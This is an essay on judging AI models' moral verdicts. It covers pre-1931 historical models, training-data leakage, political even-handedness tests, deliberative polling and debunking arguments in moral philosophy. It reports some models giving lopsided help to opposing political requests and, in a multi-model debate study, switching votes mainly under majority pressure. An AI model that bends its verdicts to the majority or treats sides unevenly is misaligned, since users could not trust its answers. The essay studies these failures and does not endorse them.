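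The talk *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests training a model on text up to 1989 and testing whether it can reinvent the web or behavioural economics. In a moral version, a researcher could pick a view that was rare in TypewriterLM's training text, such as the view that sex between men is not wrong, and count how often it appears. She would ask the model many times, in different words, whether the view is right. Then she would supply arguments that use only ideas from the period, such as John Stuart Mill's 1859 principle that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others, and ask again.

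She would also need to try arguments for the same view that contain an obvious logical gap. Suppose the model accepts the view in 2 per cent of runs without arguments and 60 per cent with good ones. If the bad arguments raise the rate to 55 per cent, the model is mostly agreeing with whoever is talking. If they raise it only to 5 per cent, the model is responding to something about the quality of the arguments, which would be hard to explain as repetition of a view it had rarely encountered in training.

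It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Yakura and colleagues asked talkie for moral verdicts in order to study people. Their 240 participants talked either to talkie or to GPT-5.5 and guessed whether it would call various contested situations good, bad or neither. Those who had talked to talkie became less inclined to think people in the past were more moral than people today. The study didn't test whether arguments could lead talkie to a view that was rare before 1931.

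Anyone who runs this test will have to account for dissent already in the training text. Jeremy Bentham asked in 1789 whether animals can suffer, and Henry Salt published *Animals' Rights* in 1892. If TypewriterLM came to condemn eating meat, it might be repeating Salt. Deleting the known dissenters would help, but the surviving record is not a fair sample of what people wrote. *Vintage Large Language Models* describes "a shadow of the future on past data", because people preserve what they care about. Libraries have probably had more reason to keep and scan the work of dissenters whom later readers admired than the work of those everybody forgot. A model could therefore seem to anticipate modern morality partly because modern readers helped choose the books it was trained on.

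Later text also gets into the training data by accident. A book from 1925 may have a preface from 1960, and catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. talkie's developers used a classifier to catch such cases, but information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations still got through. Luo and colleagues note that talkie can name the American president of 1936.

Liu describes how a cutoff can fail. He first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines, but this rule matched the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After a thorough repair, he checked for later text using signs that his cleaning rules had not used. He still found at least four whole books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

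Developers also check the cutoff by measuring how hard it is for a model to predict descriptions of events from different years. Relative to a modern model, events after 1840 were about 38 per cent harder for Lüshi-1840 to predict than events up to 1820. Yet none of these checks on the model revealed the late material that Liu already knew was in the text. Leaked moral opinions would be even harder to spot. If a model names the president of 1936, later text has clearly leaked in, but a sentence from 1960 saying that women are men's equals could have been written in 1860.

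Ability is another obstacle. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most with four possible answers:

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | English, to 1930 | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | English, 1700–1913 | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | English, to 1900 | 36.7% |
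| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | English, 1837–1899 | 33.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22 billion | English, 1800–1875 | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 4 billion | Modern | 77.4% |

Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The modern questions put the old models at some disadvantage, but talkie's programming is also limited to one-line programs and small changes to examples. If such a model failed to reach a rare moral view, it would most likely be because it couldn't follow the argument, so only success would be informative.

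Post-training can bring in modern morality even if no modern text has leaked into the old training text. talkie's developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers during training, and they accept that this made it somewhat anachronistic. A modern judge that scored kinder answers higher would teach talkie modern kindness without giving it any modern facts. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, limiting each example answer to words from one passage of old text plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". But modern models still helped choose which examples were good enough to keep, and old words can express new opinions. A researcher could avoid post-training altogether by using the base model, but a base model only continues text, so it is harder to present it with an argument and get a clear verdict.

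### Asking models to name present taboos

In a quicker, informal test using ordinary chatbots, an experimenter asked three of Anthropic's Claude models and two of OpenAI's models to name moral taboos of today that might deserve questioning. The prompt used the case of Casimir Liszinski, a Polish nobleman executed for atheism in 1689. The experimenter asked for things that are taboo to say, not just to do, and ruled out beliefs that any large group openly holds. Reaching an unpopular moral truth would often require questioning a taboo, and post-training for harmlessness might prevent a model from doing so.

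The experimenter ran the prompt ten times on each model and sorted the answers into genuine taboos, false positives and repeats. As a rule of thumb, the experimenter considered whether they would feel uncomfortable posting the claim on social media. An answer failed if philosophers or religious groups already discuss the question openly, as they do the claim that death is bad in itself. The models found genuine taboos much of the time. GPT-4o did noticeably worse than the others, though ten runs are too few for a reliable ranking. With an earlier version of the prompt, one model reported a taboo against saying that a person can have a deeper relationship with another human than with a dog.

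This scoring doesn't require knowing which moral views are true, because whether a claim is taboo is a fact about society. But it depends on one person's sense of what is embarrassing to say, which would differ in Lagos or Stockholm. And because the scoring doesn't measure whether a taboo is mistaken, a model could get full marks by listing taboos that protect people from real harm. The experimenter acknowledged this, and that the models may have memorized the answers from existing lists of dangerous ideas.

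### An inherited view can be true

Suppose researchers showed that model A took its verdict on meat from animal advocates, and that model B reached its verdict on abortion by an argument nobody had ever written down. Neither finding would settle whether the model's verdict is right. Nearly every model inherited the view that slavery is wrong, as most people did from their parents and teachers, and the view is still correct. Original reasoning can also go badly wrong, because valid steps from one false premise can lead to a new and monstrous conclusion. Whether the cause of a view can ever be a reason to trust it less is a question about debunking arguments, and answering it takes more than a finding that the view came from training.

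Experiments with historical models are especially likely to confuse where a view came from with whether it is true, because someone has to choose which later ideas to test for. *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes testing for later ideas "we know to be good". That works for the web, which is obviously useful. In ethics, which later ideas count as good depends on who is judging and when. If a model trained on text up to 1850 proposed sterilising people with disabilities for the good of future generations, the professors and writers who later campaigned for eugenics would probably have praised its foresight. Most people today would call the same proposal a moral disaster.

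The researcher can avoid this by choosing target views only for their rarity in the old text. The targets would then include views that later generations rejected as well as views they adopted. The researcher would report how far good and bad arguments changed the model's position on each. Such a result could be evidence that A reasoned or that B did.

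## Consistency, information and deliberation as tests

An observer can also set aside where a view came from and check whether the reasoner's beliefs are consistent, whether it has the facts right, and whether its view survives a discussion with people who disagree. An observer can check all of this for model A, model B or the public without first deciding whether eating meat or early abortion is wrong.

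### A dog, a pig and three claims

Suppose someone accepts these three claims:

1. Dogs' suffering matters greatly, so much that it would be wrong to farm dogs the way people farm pigs.
2. Pigs do not differ from dogs in any relevant way.
3. Pig farming is acceptable.

The claims can't all be true. Without the second half of claim 1, a person could reconcile them by saying that suffering matters greatly but eating bacon matters more. There are eight ways to accept or reject three claims, and consistency rules out only the one that accepts them all. A vegetarian can reject claim 3. Someone else might reject claim 2, arguing that dogs have been people's companions for thousands of years and that this created duties nobody has to pigs. A third person might reject claim 1 and see nothing wrong with dog farms.

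The same holds for degrees of confidence. At least one of the three claims is false, so a person's doubts about them must add up to at least 100 per cent. If he is 95 per cent sure of claim 1 and 90 per cent sure of claim 2, those doubts total 15 per cent, so he can be at most 15 per cent sure that pig farming is acceptable. But if he is 95 per cent sure of claim 1 and 90 per cent sure that pig farming is acceptable, he can be at most 15 per cent sure of claim 2, that pigs and dogs don't differ in a relevant way. Both positions are coherent, and which claim he rejects depends on which ones he was surer of to begin with.

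Much of the dispute is about what counts as "relevant". Biologists can compare how pigs and dogs feel pain, remember and form bonds, but they can't discover this way whether being a traditional companion makes a moral difference. If every difference were relevant, claim 2 would be false, because pigs have hooves and dogs don't. If a relevant difference is one that could justify different treatment, claim 2 is already a moral claim, and people who disagree about eating meat will often disagree about it too.

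Opponents of abortion can build a matching triad: killing a newborn is wrong, early embryos do not differ from newborns in any relevant way, and early abortion is acceptable. Supporters of abortion rights usually reject the second claim, since an early embryo can't think or feel. Opponents reject the third, and a few philosophers have rejected the first. Looking for such conflicts therefore favors neither side. It could count against A as easily as B, for instance if A condemned pig farms but saw nothing wrong with fishing and could name no relevant difference.

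It is also easy to hold terrible views consistently. A man who thinks that no suffering matters except his own has nothing to reconcile, whereas a kind person who loves her dog and eats bacon may have beliefs that conflict. If they do, at least one of them is false, but the man's beliefs could all be false despite being consistent.

### What contradictions reveal about reliability

When a model gives opposite answers to the same question in two wordings, an examiner knows that one answer is wrong without knowing which. Suppose a model answers many yes-or-no moral questions, each in two wordings, and contradicts itself on a share f of them. On those questions, exactly half of its answers are correct. On the rest, anywhere from none to all of its answers could be correct. The model's average reliability, r, therefore lies between f/2 and 1 − f/2.

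If a model contradicts itself on 40 per cent of questions, its reliability is between 0.2 and 0.8. At 20 per cent, roughly the rate of the best models in the fable test *MORABLES*, reliability could be at most 0.9. A model that never contradicts itself could have any reliability from 0 to 1. So an examiner without an answer key can use contradictions to rule out high reliability, but can't use consistency to establish it.

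The calculation assumes that the two wordings mean the same thing, and often they don't. Himmelreich's models gave different answers when he asked whether an act was permissible than when he asked "Should I...?", but a person could reasonably think an act permissible and still not recommend it.

Rewording can also change a model's results for reasons that have little to do with moral reasoning. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three major theories of ethics. They gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting marks for missing expected claims and for adding wrong ones. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, which looks poor.

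The researchers then kept the arguments but changed the instructions, and tested five models, most of them newer. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find, its score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 0.52 to 0.68. A short explanation of what counts as an argument helped most of the models. Asking for only the most likely conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20. When every model got the same improved instructions, the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

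Some of the low scores came from the marking. A model could get zero for listing "deception is wrong" and "promise-breaking is wrong" as separate conclusions when the expected answer combined them. Kierans and colleagues also found that removing the encyclopedia passage barely hurt the models' performance and often improved it, probably because the models had already learned these famous arguments in training. The exercise therefore does little to rule out imitation. It measures how well models fill in arguments, not which verdicts they reach, but an examiner who finds a contradiction in a model's answers should likewise check whether the test is at fault. The model may have misunderstood one of the questions, and a third wording would help to find out.

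### Swapping the political sides

Developers use a related method to look for political bias. They give a model two requests from opposite sides of the same topic, such as requests for essays defending Democratic and Republican health policy, and compare the help it gives. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores low on even-handedness.

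Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The company also counted how often responses acknowledged opposing views. Opus 4.1 did so most often, but in only 46 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than its predecessor to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions.

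Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the models' responses, including its own. It doesn't seem to have favoured itself, since two other models scored higher, and when GPT-5 graded a sample of the same responses, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. But graders can agree because they share a habit, and they can also differ about what even-handedness is. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The two graders differed most over Llama 4.

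According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI used its own test and found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. This is compatible with GPT-5's fifth place out of six in Anthropic's ranking, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its predecessors and Anthropic compared it with competing models.

Testing a model with paired requests avoids deciding which party is right, but it assumes that the two sides deserve similar treatment. Anthropic's graders look for evidence of similar strength in both responses. Some requests are for research that supports a claim, and if far more research supports one side, two equally impressive answers would mislead at least one of the users.

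The test's designer also has to decide which disagreements to include. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to make the best case for "most viewpoints". Few people would want a model to score badly for arguing better against slavery than for it. Eating meat is harder to classify. If the American public's acceptance of it counts as a consensus, a model could give vegetarians a brief, grudging answer without being considered biased. A designer in 1750 would have faced the same decision about slavery and might have decided badly. Anthropic accepts that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

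We also can't infer the model's own verdict from a high score. Model A could write equally good essays for and against eating meat and still condemn eating meat when asked for its view.

To test whether a model's verdicts are consistent, a researcher could describe a mayor who takes a bribe and change only the mayor's party. Hardly anyone thinks the party affects whether the bribe was wrong, so almost everyone would count it as a failure if the model excused one mayor and condemned the other. Replacing a pig with a dog is a more contested test, because people disagree about whether the difference between the two animals matters morally.

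### What people would think if they knew more

A model has read far more than any member of the public, so it might depart from majority opinion simply because it is better informed. Political scientists have a method for estimating what the public would think if it knew more. Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, applied it to two large American election surveys, from 1988 and 1992. In outline, it works like this:

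1. Researchers ask a large sample of people for their opinions on policies, for details such as age, income and education, and for answers to factual questions about politics.
2. They give each person a knowledge score.
3. They fit a statistical model that predicts opinions from knowledge and personal details together. It allows knowledge to have different effects in different groups.
4. They raise everyone's knowledge score to the maximum, change nothing else, and calculate what each person would then be likely to say.
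5. They add up these predicted opinions and compare the total with the real survey.

An invented example shows how much the fourth step can matter. A survey asks 600 tenants and 400 homeowners about rent control. A fifth of the tenants are well informed, and 40 per cent of them support it, compared with 70 per cent of the other tenants. Half of the homeowners are well informed, and 50 per cent of them support it, compared with 40 per cent of the other homeowners. In total, 564 of the 1,000 people support rent control. If every tenant answered like a well-informed tenant and every homeowner like a well-informed homeowner, only 440 would. This adjustment turns a majority for the policy into a majority against it, even though it raises support among homeowners.

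Althaus found that real surveys can make the public look more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than it would be if everyone were equally well informed. In this line of work, the simulated, better-informed public is broadly more liberal than the real one on social issues such as abortion, and more conservative about how much the government should do in the economy. Althaus calls the gap a bias, so he measures bias against yet another baseline, what the public would think if it knew more.

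On abortion, the estimate would count against model B if well-informed people were more likely to be right. An opponent of abortion has good reason to question that. Political knowledge tests include questions such as which party controls Congress, and knowing the answer seems unlikely to help anyone judge the moral status of an embryo. People who know such things may also have spent years at universities where most of their friends supported abortion rights. Researchers can control for education, but they rarely have data on those friends.

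People's moral concerns can also affect what they know. If a survey tested knowledge of pig farms, people who already cared about pigs would probably do best, since they are the ones who read about pig farms. The calculation would then treat their concern for animals as an effect of their knowledge and assign it to everyone else.

Althaus himself leaves open whether the method predicts what a better-informed public would come to think. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Information Effects* (2010), he considers whether the gaps arise mainly because knowledge spreads through some parts of the public faster than others. If so, a gap might close by itself once the slower groups caught up.

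A researcher who applied the method to meat would also have to choose which facts to ask about, since a survey can't cover them all. Animal advocates would want to ask how long a sow spends in a crate too narrow to turn around in. Farmers might prefer questions about what happens to a rural town when its largest employer closes. Even if all the answers were accurate, the test could still favor one side, because including a fact implies that it matters.

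### America in One Room

Researchers can also inform real people and let them argue, instead of simulating better-informed ones. In September 2019 a group of organisations brought registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend experiment called America in One Room. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that they recruited 526 people by stratified random sampling and that all but three finished. A control group of 844 stayed at home and answered essentially the same questionnaires.

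The participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), before and after the weekend. In between, they read arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from opposing sides had checked. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13 with trained moderators and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They did not have to reach an agreement, and the last questionnaire was confidential.

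Such a meeting could have made divisions worse, because people tend to argue against evidence they dislike and accept what suits them, and like-minded groups often become more extreme as they talk. Fishkin and colleagues used mixed groups, balanced materials and a confidential questionnaire to weaken these effects.

Opinions changed substantially, though not always in the same direction. The table shows some of the changes for the whole sample, taken from the project's executive summary, *America in One Room*.

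| Proposal | Support before | Support after | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 37% | 22% | Left |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 45% | 25% | Left |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 60% | 80% | Left |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 35% | 25% | Left |
| Cut emissions through taxes and market incentives | 61% | 72% | Left |
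| A $15 federal minimum wage | 54% | 39% | Right |
| A government bond for every child born | 43% | 13% | Right |
| Public health insurance for everyone ("Medicare for All") | 48% | 40% | Right |
| Universal basic income | 17% | 10% | Right |

Republicans accounted for most of the movement on immigration and Democrats for most of it on the economy. Both parties moved left on refugees, and the gap between them narrowed because Republicans moved further. But on the Green New Deal, a plan for large investments in infrastructure and renewable energy, the average gap widened slightly, though this could be due to chance.

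The control group hardly changed, so the week's news can't explain the results. But we can't tell from this comparison which part of the weekend was responsible. Participants' scores on seven factual questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent, about one more correct answer each, while the control group's rose by one point. Yet Fishkin and colleagues report that in earlier events of this kind that tested the parts separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This raises doubts about estimates of fully informed opinion. Either a briefing booklet is a poor substitute for years of following politics, or knowledge is not the main reason well-informed people think differently.

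The changes may not have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), a teaching website, says that the weekend moderated political attitudes in the short run, and asks students why participants went back to their old views. However, in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later and found significant differences in how people intended to vote. Participants could have returned to their old policy positions and still have come to see the candidates differently. A view that fades once people go home also isn't necessarily wrong, since it may fade because their friends never heard the arguments.

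### Mixed directions and one-sided results

Simulated and real voters both moved left on some issues and right on others. A process rigged for one party would probably not produce that pattern, so the mixed results are some evidence that these methods are fair between left and right.

If a process shifts opinion in only one direction, that doesn't prove the process was unfair. Suppose opponents of immigration greatly overestimate how many immigrants there are, while supporters have the number roughly right. Correcting the number would move opinion in only one direction, but the correction would still be fair. People who hold a mistaken view often have more factual errors to correct. To show that a process is unfair, a critic has to find a fault in the process itself, such as a false statement in the briefing booklet or a moderator who cut people off.

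Mixed results can also hide a bias toward the centre. *America in One Room* reports that the most polarizing proposals from both left and right generally lost support, while several more centrist ones gained it. A process that always pulled people toward the centre would produce this same mixture. The centrist proposals may have been better, or balanced booklets and polite discussion between opposing camps may make any middle position look sensible, including a bad one. In 1800, a weekend like this might well have favoured milder treatment of slaves over abolition. Model A's verdict on meat is extreme by American standards, so even a very fair-minded group could reject it for being extreme.

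The Dallas proposals were about policy, which mixes facts and values. Democrats became less supportive of the $15 minimum wage, and the executive summary suggests this may be because they realized its effects would vary by place. If so, they learned something about wages without changing their values.

### When models deliberate

Models can deliberate too. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five models from American and Chinese developers 1,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must harm one group or another. The models first voted separately. If they disagreed, they saw one another's votes and reasons and debated for up to five rounds, stopping as soon as they were unanimous. Debate worked in the sense that the models ended up unanimous in 95 per cent of cases.

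The researchers compared the models' choices with those on the Moral Machine, a website where people around the world had made 40 million decisions about similar dilemmas. They calculated how much each feature of the potential victims, such as age or species, affected whom the models and the people chose to spare. The average distance between the models' figures and people's rose from 0.209 before the debates to 0.315 afterwards.

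Species accounted for much of the change. On a scale where 1 means always saving humans over animals and 0 means ignoring species, people scored about 0.59. The models' separate votes averaged close to that only because they differed so much, with Grok 4 Fast scoring 1.00 and Llama 3.3 scoring 0.14. After the debates, every model scored at least 0.95. The models also moved further from people in how strongly they favoured saving more lives, which fits the earlier finding in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They moved closer to people on age and gender.

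Todorov and colleagues describe the groups as more "misaligned" after debate, using human preferences as the standard, as the labels in many other studies do. They write that they "cannot and will not" claim that the collective decisions were morally worse. Opponents of speciesism would probably think they were, at least for species, since debate eliminated whatever concern for animals Llama had shown. Someone who believes that a human life always comes before an animal's would think that debate had corrected the models' mistakes.

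The people in the comparison also answered by clicking on a website, without deliberating, and nobody knows what they would have chosen after discussing the dilemmas. In Dallas, support for some proposals changed by 20 or 30 percentage points over one weekend of deliberation, while the control group's views did not change. By the standard used for the models, the Dallas voters' change would count as misalignment with the American public.

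The better reason to distrust the models' debates is how they reached agreement. A model that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote as one that started in the majority. The odds also rose about fivefold with every extra 100 words of argument, and longer arguments aren't always better. In Dallas, participants could keep their final opinions private, while the models voted in front of one another until they agreed or ran out of rounds. A fairer trial would let each model read all the arguments without seeing how many others supported them, and then vote alone. That wouldn't show whether the verdicts were right, but they would no longer depend on which opinion happened to start with three votes out of five.

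### Facts and moral weight

These tests can expose different kinds of error, and factual errors are the easiest to correct without taking sides. A meat-eater who thinks pigs can't feel pain is mistaken, and so is an opponent of abortion who thinks a six-week embryo can. Correcting the first error helps model A's case, and correcting the second removes a possible argument for model B's, but neither correction depends on who is right about meat or abortion.

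Such factual corrections can settle a moral dispute even when the two sides still weigh the interests involved differently. Suppose a person thinks farming a pig is wrong if the pig's suffering, multiplied by the weight he gives to a pig compared with a human, is greater than the benefit to people. If the suffering is 10 units and the benefit is 2, anyone who gives pigs a weight above 0.2 should condemn farming them. Model A gives them 0.5 and condemns it, while a meat-eater gives them 0.1 and accepts it. Now suppose it turns out that people would enjoy other food nearly as much, so that the benefit is only 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.05, and the meat-eater should condemn pig farming too, although he still gives pigs only a fifth of the weight that A does.

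The facts could also have left the benefit at 2. Then even if A and the meat-eater were each perfectly consistent, knew everything about farms and had listened to each other for a whole weekend, they would still disagree. No survey of pigs or people measures the weight itself. The facts may matter even less with embryos. A defender of model B can accept everything scientists know about the nervous system of a six-week embryo and still want to protect it, because his reason may never have been that it could feel.

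## Discounting a moral view because of what caused it

Suppose model A and a meat-eater still disagree after checking their facts and hearing each other's arguments. The meat-eater may then stop talking about pigs and start talking about A's training. A only condemns meat, he says, because the people who rated its answers were liberals. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. In its simplest form it runs like this:

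1. Cause C produced the belief.
2. C does not track the moral truth, which means that C would have been just as likely to produce the belief if the belief were false.
3. So the belief loses the support that C seemed to give it.

Losing support doesn't make a belief false. Suppose an observer puts the probability that raising animals for meat is wrong at 0.3. He thinks A's training was four times as likely to lead to a condemnation if the condemnation is correct as if it is mistaken, so A's verdict raises his confidence to 0.63. If he then learns that A's training doesn't track the truth, he should return to 0.3. He should go lower only if the training favours mistakes. For example, if it was four times as likely to lead to a condemnation if the condemnation is mistaken as if it is correct, his confidence should fall to 0.10.

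### The same argument against both models

A critic of model A can argue that its verdict deserves no weight because it came from raters' politics and from text by educated Westerners, neither of which has anything to do with whether farming pigs is wrong. A critic of model B can make the same argument about religious text and old prejudices about women. Experiments that change a model's training data could confirm that these influences caused either model's verdict, but they can't confirm that the influences are irrelevant to whether the verdict is right.

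People disagree about step 2 in predictable ways. A vegetarian may say that educated people have read more about what pigs feel, so their opinions are connected to the truth. A farmer may answer that most of them have no experience with pigs. Atheists and believers disagree about whether scripture is any guide to the ethics of abortion. *Debunking and fully apt belief* (2018) notes that scholars disagree about whether a well-confirmed scientific explanation of religious belief would debunk it. Philosophers disagree just as much about evolutionary explanations of moral belief. Tracing B's verdict to religious text therefore doesn't settle whether to discount it. Prejudice against women is a more promising target, since few people would defend it as a source of moral knowledge. But old texts contain plenty of both prejudice against women and concern for the embryo, so the critic would have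 to show that the prejudice produced the verdict and the concern didn't.

We also can't test step 2 in the usual way. To find out whether a thermometer tracks the temperature, you can warm the room and see whether the reading rises. But nobody can make pigs stop mattering morally, keep everything else about them the same, and see whether A's raters still object to eating them. An observer could check whether the raters are usually right about other moral questions, but that requires answers that everyone accepts as correct.

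Some causes are easier to judge. If a programming error had made A's verdict depend on a coin toss, vegetarians and meat-eaters would agree, without relying on their views about pigs, that the verdict was worthless as evidence. The same goes for a verdict that changes with the order of the answer options. Raters' politics are harder to judge because they affect a model through moral convictions that may be right.

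### Berker's objection to Greene and Singer

The best-known dispute about step 2 concerns the trolley problem. Most people approve of hitting a switch that turns a runaway trolley away from five workmen and towards one, but disapprove of pushing a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this too kills one to save five. The psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered such cases, and proposed that deliberate reasoning competes with quick emotional reactions. On their account, reasoning leads to consequentialist judgments, which go by outcomes such as the number of survivors, and emotion leads to deontological judgments, which forbid some acts even when the outcome would be better. Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer concluded that people should discount the deontological judgments but not the consequentialist ones.

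Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, argues that the brain scans do nothing to support this conclusion. He begins with three bad arguments that he thinks make it look stronger than it is:

- Emotion produces deontological judgments, so they are unreliable. But many philosophers regard emotion as a way of noticing what matters, and the argument gives no reason to think they are wrong.
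- Emotional reactions are rough shortcuts in other areas, so they are probably rough shortcuts in ethics. But psychologists can call a shortcut in probability unreliable because they know the right answers. In ethics the right answers are what people are arguing about.
- Deontological judgments are left over from an environment that people no longer live in. But evolution presumably also lies behind consequentialist judgments, and behind people's ability to do science.

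Berker takes more seriously a fourth argument, that deontological judgments deserve no weight because they respond to whether a killing is "up close and personal", which makes no moral difference. He points out that "this makes no moral difference" is itself a moral judgment, which Greene and Singer did not get from brain scans. The argument would be exactly as strong without any mention of emotion or evolution. An opponent can also argue in the same way against consequentialist thinking, by saying that it overlooks something that matters, such as the fact that the man on the footbridge is a separate person and not an amount of well-being to be added to a total.

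He then imagines the most helpful result that neuroscience could offer, which is that the brain region active whenever people make some obvious logical mistake is also active when they have a certain moral intuition. If the intuition is that killing babies is wrong, the scan would not justify killing babies. It might usefully prompt someone to look for a logical mistake in the intuition, but the mistake, if there was one, would be the reason to drop the intuition.

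### Greene's answer

In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, which he describes as a work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that his argument needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science irrelevant. Suppose researchers find that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. To conclude that some of those decisions are unfair, people also have to accept that juries should ignore race. No experiment shows that they should, but it would be silly to say that the experiments contributed nothing.

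He makes a similar argument about the footbridge. In a 2009 experiment, he and his colleagues gave separate groups of people different versions of the story. Approval was 31 per cent when the man would be pushed by hand and 33 per cent when he would be pushed with a pole. When a switch would drop him through a trapdoor, approval was 59 per cent if the switch was next to him and 63 per cent if it was somewhere else. The researchers also asked people what they really expected to happen, and doubts about whether pushing would work explained little. Hardly anyone of any moral school thinks it matters in itself whether a killer uses his muscles or a switch. So people's judgments about these cases depend on at least one thing that they themselves consider irrelevant.

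This seems a good answer to part of Berker's objection. The premise is still a moral one, but both sides accept it, so using it doesn't beg the question. The experiment doesn't show which judgments are mistaken, though, because a person could become consistent by approving of the push or by condemning the trapdoor. Greene blames the emotional reaction, because someone who only counted lives would judge all four versions alike. He admits that deontological thinking may still be mostly right and that people may apply it badly in their intuitive judgments. His later and fuller case, *Beyond point-and-shoot morality* (2014), argues that moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, replies that neither this argument nor Greene's debunking of the taboo against incest succeeds.

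The jury example suggests that someone can make a debunking argument about a language model without first settling the ethics of meat or abortion, by finding a cause that both sides already consider irrelevant. If A condemned the killing of calves much more often when a story called them pretty, vegetarians and meat-eaters could agree that A was partly responding to looks. If B condemned an abortion more harshly when the woman was poor, opponents of abortion should be as troubled as anyone, since her income makes no difference to the embryo. But the two sides don't already agree that the influence of text by educated Westerners is irrelevant.

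### Evolution as a cause of every moral view

Some debunking arguments are far more ambitious. Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Animals that attacked their own young left few descendants. She suggests that if people had evolved more like lions, men might feel that circumstances sometimes called for killing other men's children. She treats the evolutionary details as speculative and asks what would follow if they were roughly right.

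Street argues against moral realism. A realist has to explain how evolution is related to independent moral truths. If there is no relation, evolution has pushed human values around much as wind and tides push a boat that someone hopes will reach Bermuda, and those values could match the truth only by an enormous coincidence. The realist may answer that there is a relation, because ancestors who could recognise moral truths survived better. Street replies that biology has a simpler explanation. Ancestors who felt they should look after their children had more surviving children, whether or not the feeling was correct. Adding independent moral truths complicates this explanation without explaining anything more.

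She doesn't think careful reflection can rescue the realist. People can only test a moral judgment against their other moral judgments, so if evolution has contaminated nearly all of them, it has also contaminated the ones they test against. She finds it far-fetched that people's moral beliefs are mostly false, and concludes instead that realism is false. If moral truth depends on people's own attitudes, evolution can't have led those attitudes as a whole away from it.

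Street's argument applies equally to A and B. A's verdict draws on the human aversion to suffering, and B's on the human urge to protect the very young. The public's acceptance of meat draws on an appetite that kept its ancestors alive. Evolution probably helped shape all three, so anyone who cites it only against the view they dislike is being selective.

### Vavova's reply

Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that people who try to debunk all of morality are left without the premises they need. She considers a principle they might use, which requires people to give up any belief they have no good independent reason to think true. People would then also have to give up their belief in tables and chairs, because they can't check all their senses without using at least one of them. The argument becomes an ordinary sceptical one that applies to everything, so evolution has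 no special role in it.

The other principle requires people to give up a belief if they have good reason to think it mistaken. Vavova accepts this one, but under it the debunker has to supply the reason, by showing that the moral beliefs that helped people survive differ from the true ones. Doing so takes moral beliefs. For example, distrusting people who looked different may once have been useful, but citing this as a case where evolution led people astray assumes that racism is wrong. If no moral beliefs are allowed, morality could be about anything, and nobody can say whether evolution led people towards it or away from it. If some are allowed, a realist can use them too. She can say that pain is bad and survival is usually good, and that evolution led people to avoid pain and seek survival. The argument then casts much less doubt on morality than it seemed to.

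There may be a way around this. Imagine that everyone got their moral code from a roulette wheel with 37 incompatible codes. At most one is correct, so each person could work out, without using any moral belief, that their chance of having the right one was no better than 1 in 37. Koon (2021) argues that evolutionary debunking of moral realism is fairly secure, provided that people should match their confidence to how reliable their way of forming beliefs appears to be. How far this helps depends on how much evolution is like a roulette wheel. Evolution favours some results, notably survival and care for children, and whether those have anything to do with morality is itself a moral question. *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents the debunker with a different choice: either people have no reason to worry about their moral beliefs, or they have one but can correct themselves.

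Vavova thinks debunking often works when it targets only a few beliefs. In one experiment, people preferred job candidates with stereotypically white names to candidates with stereotypically black names, although the CVs were otherwise identical. Most employers agree that a name is not a qualification, so they have good reason by their own standards to distrust these choices, without needing a theory of human evolution. She proposes as a rule of thumb that the more beliefs a debunking argument attacks, the weaker it can be.

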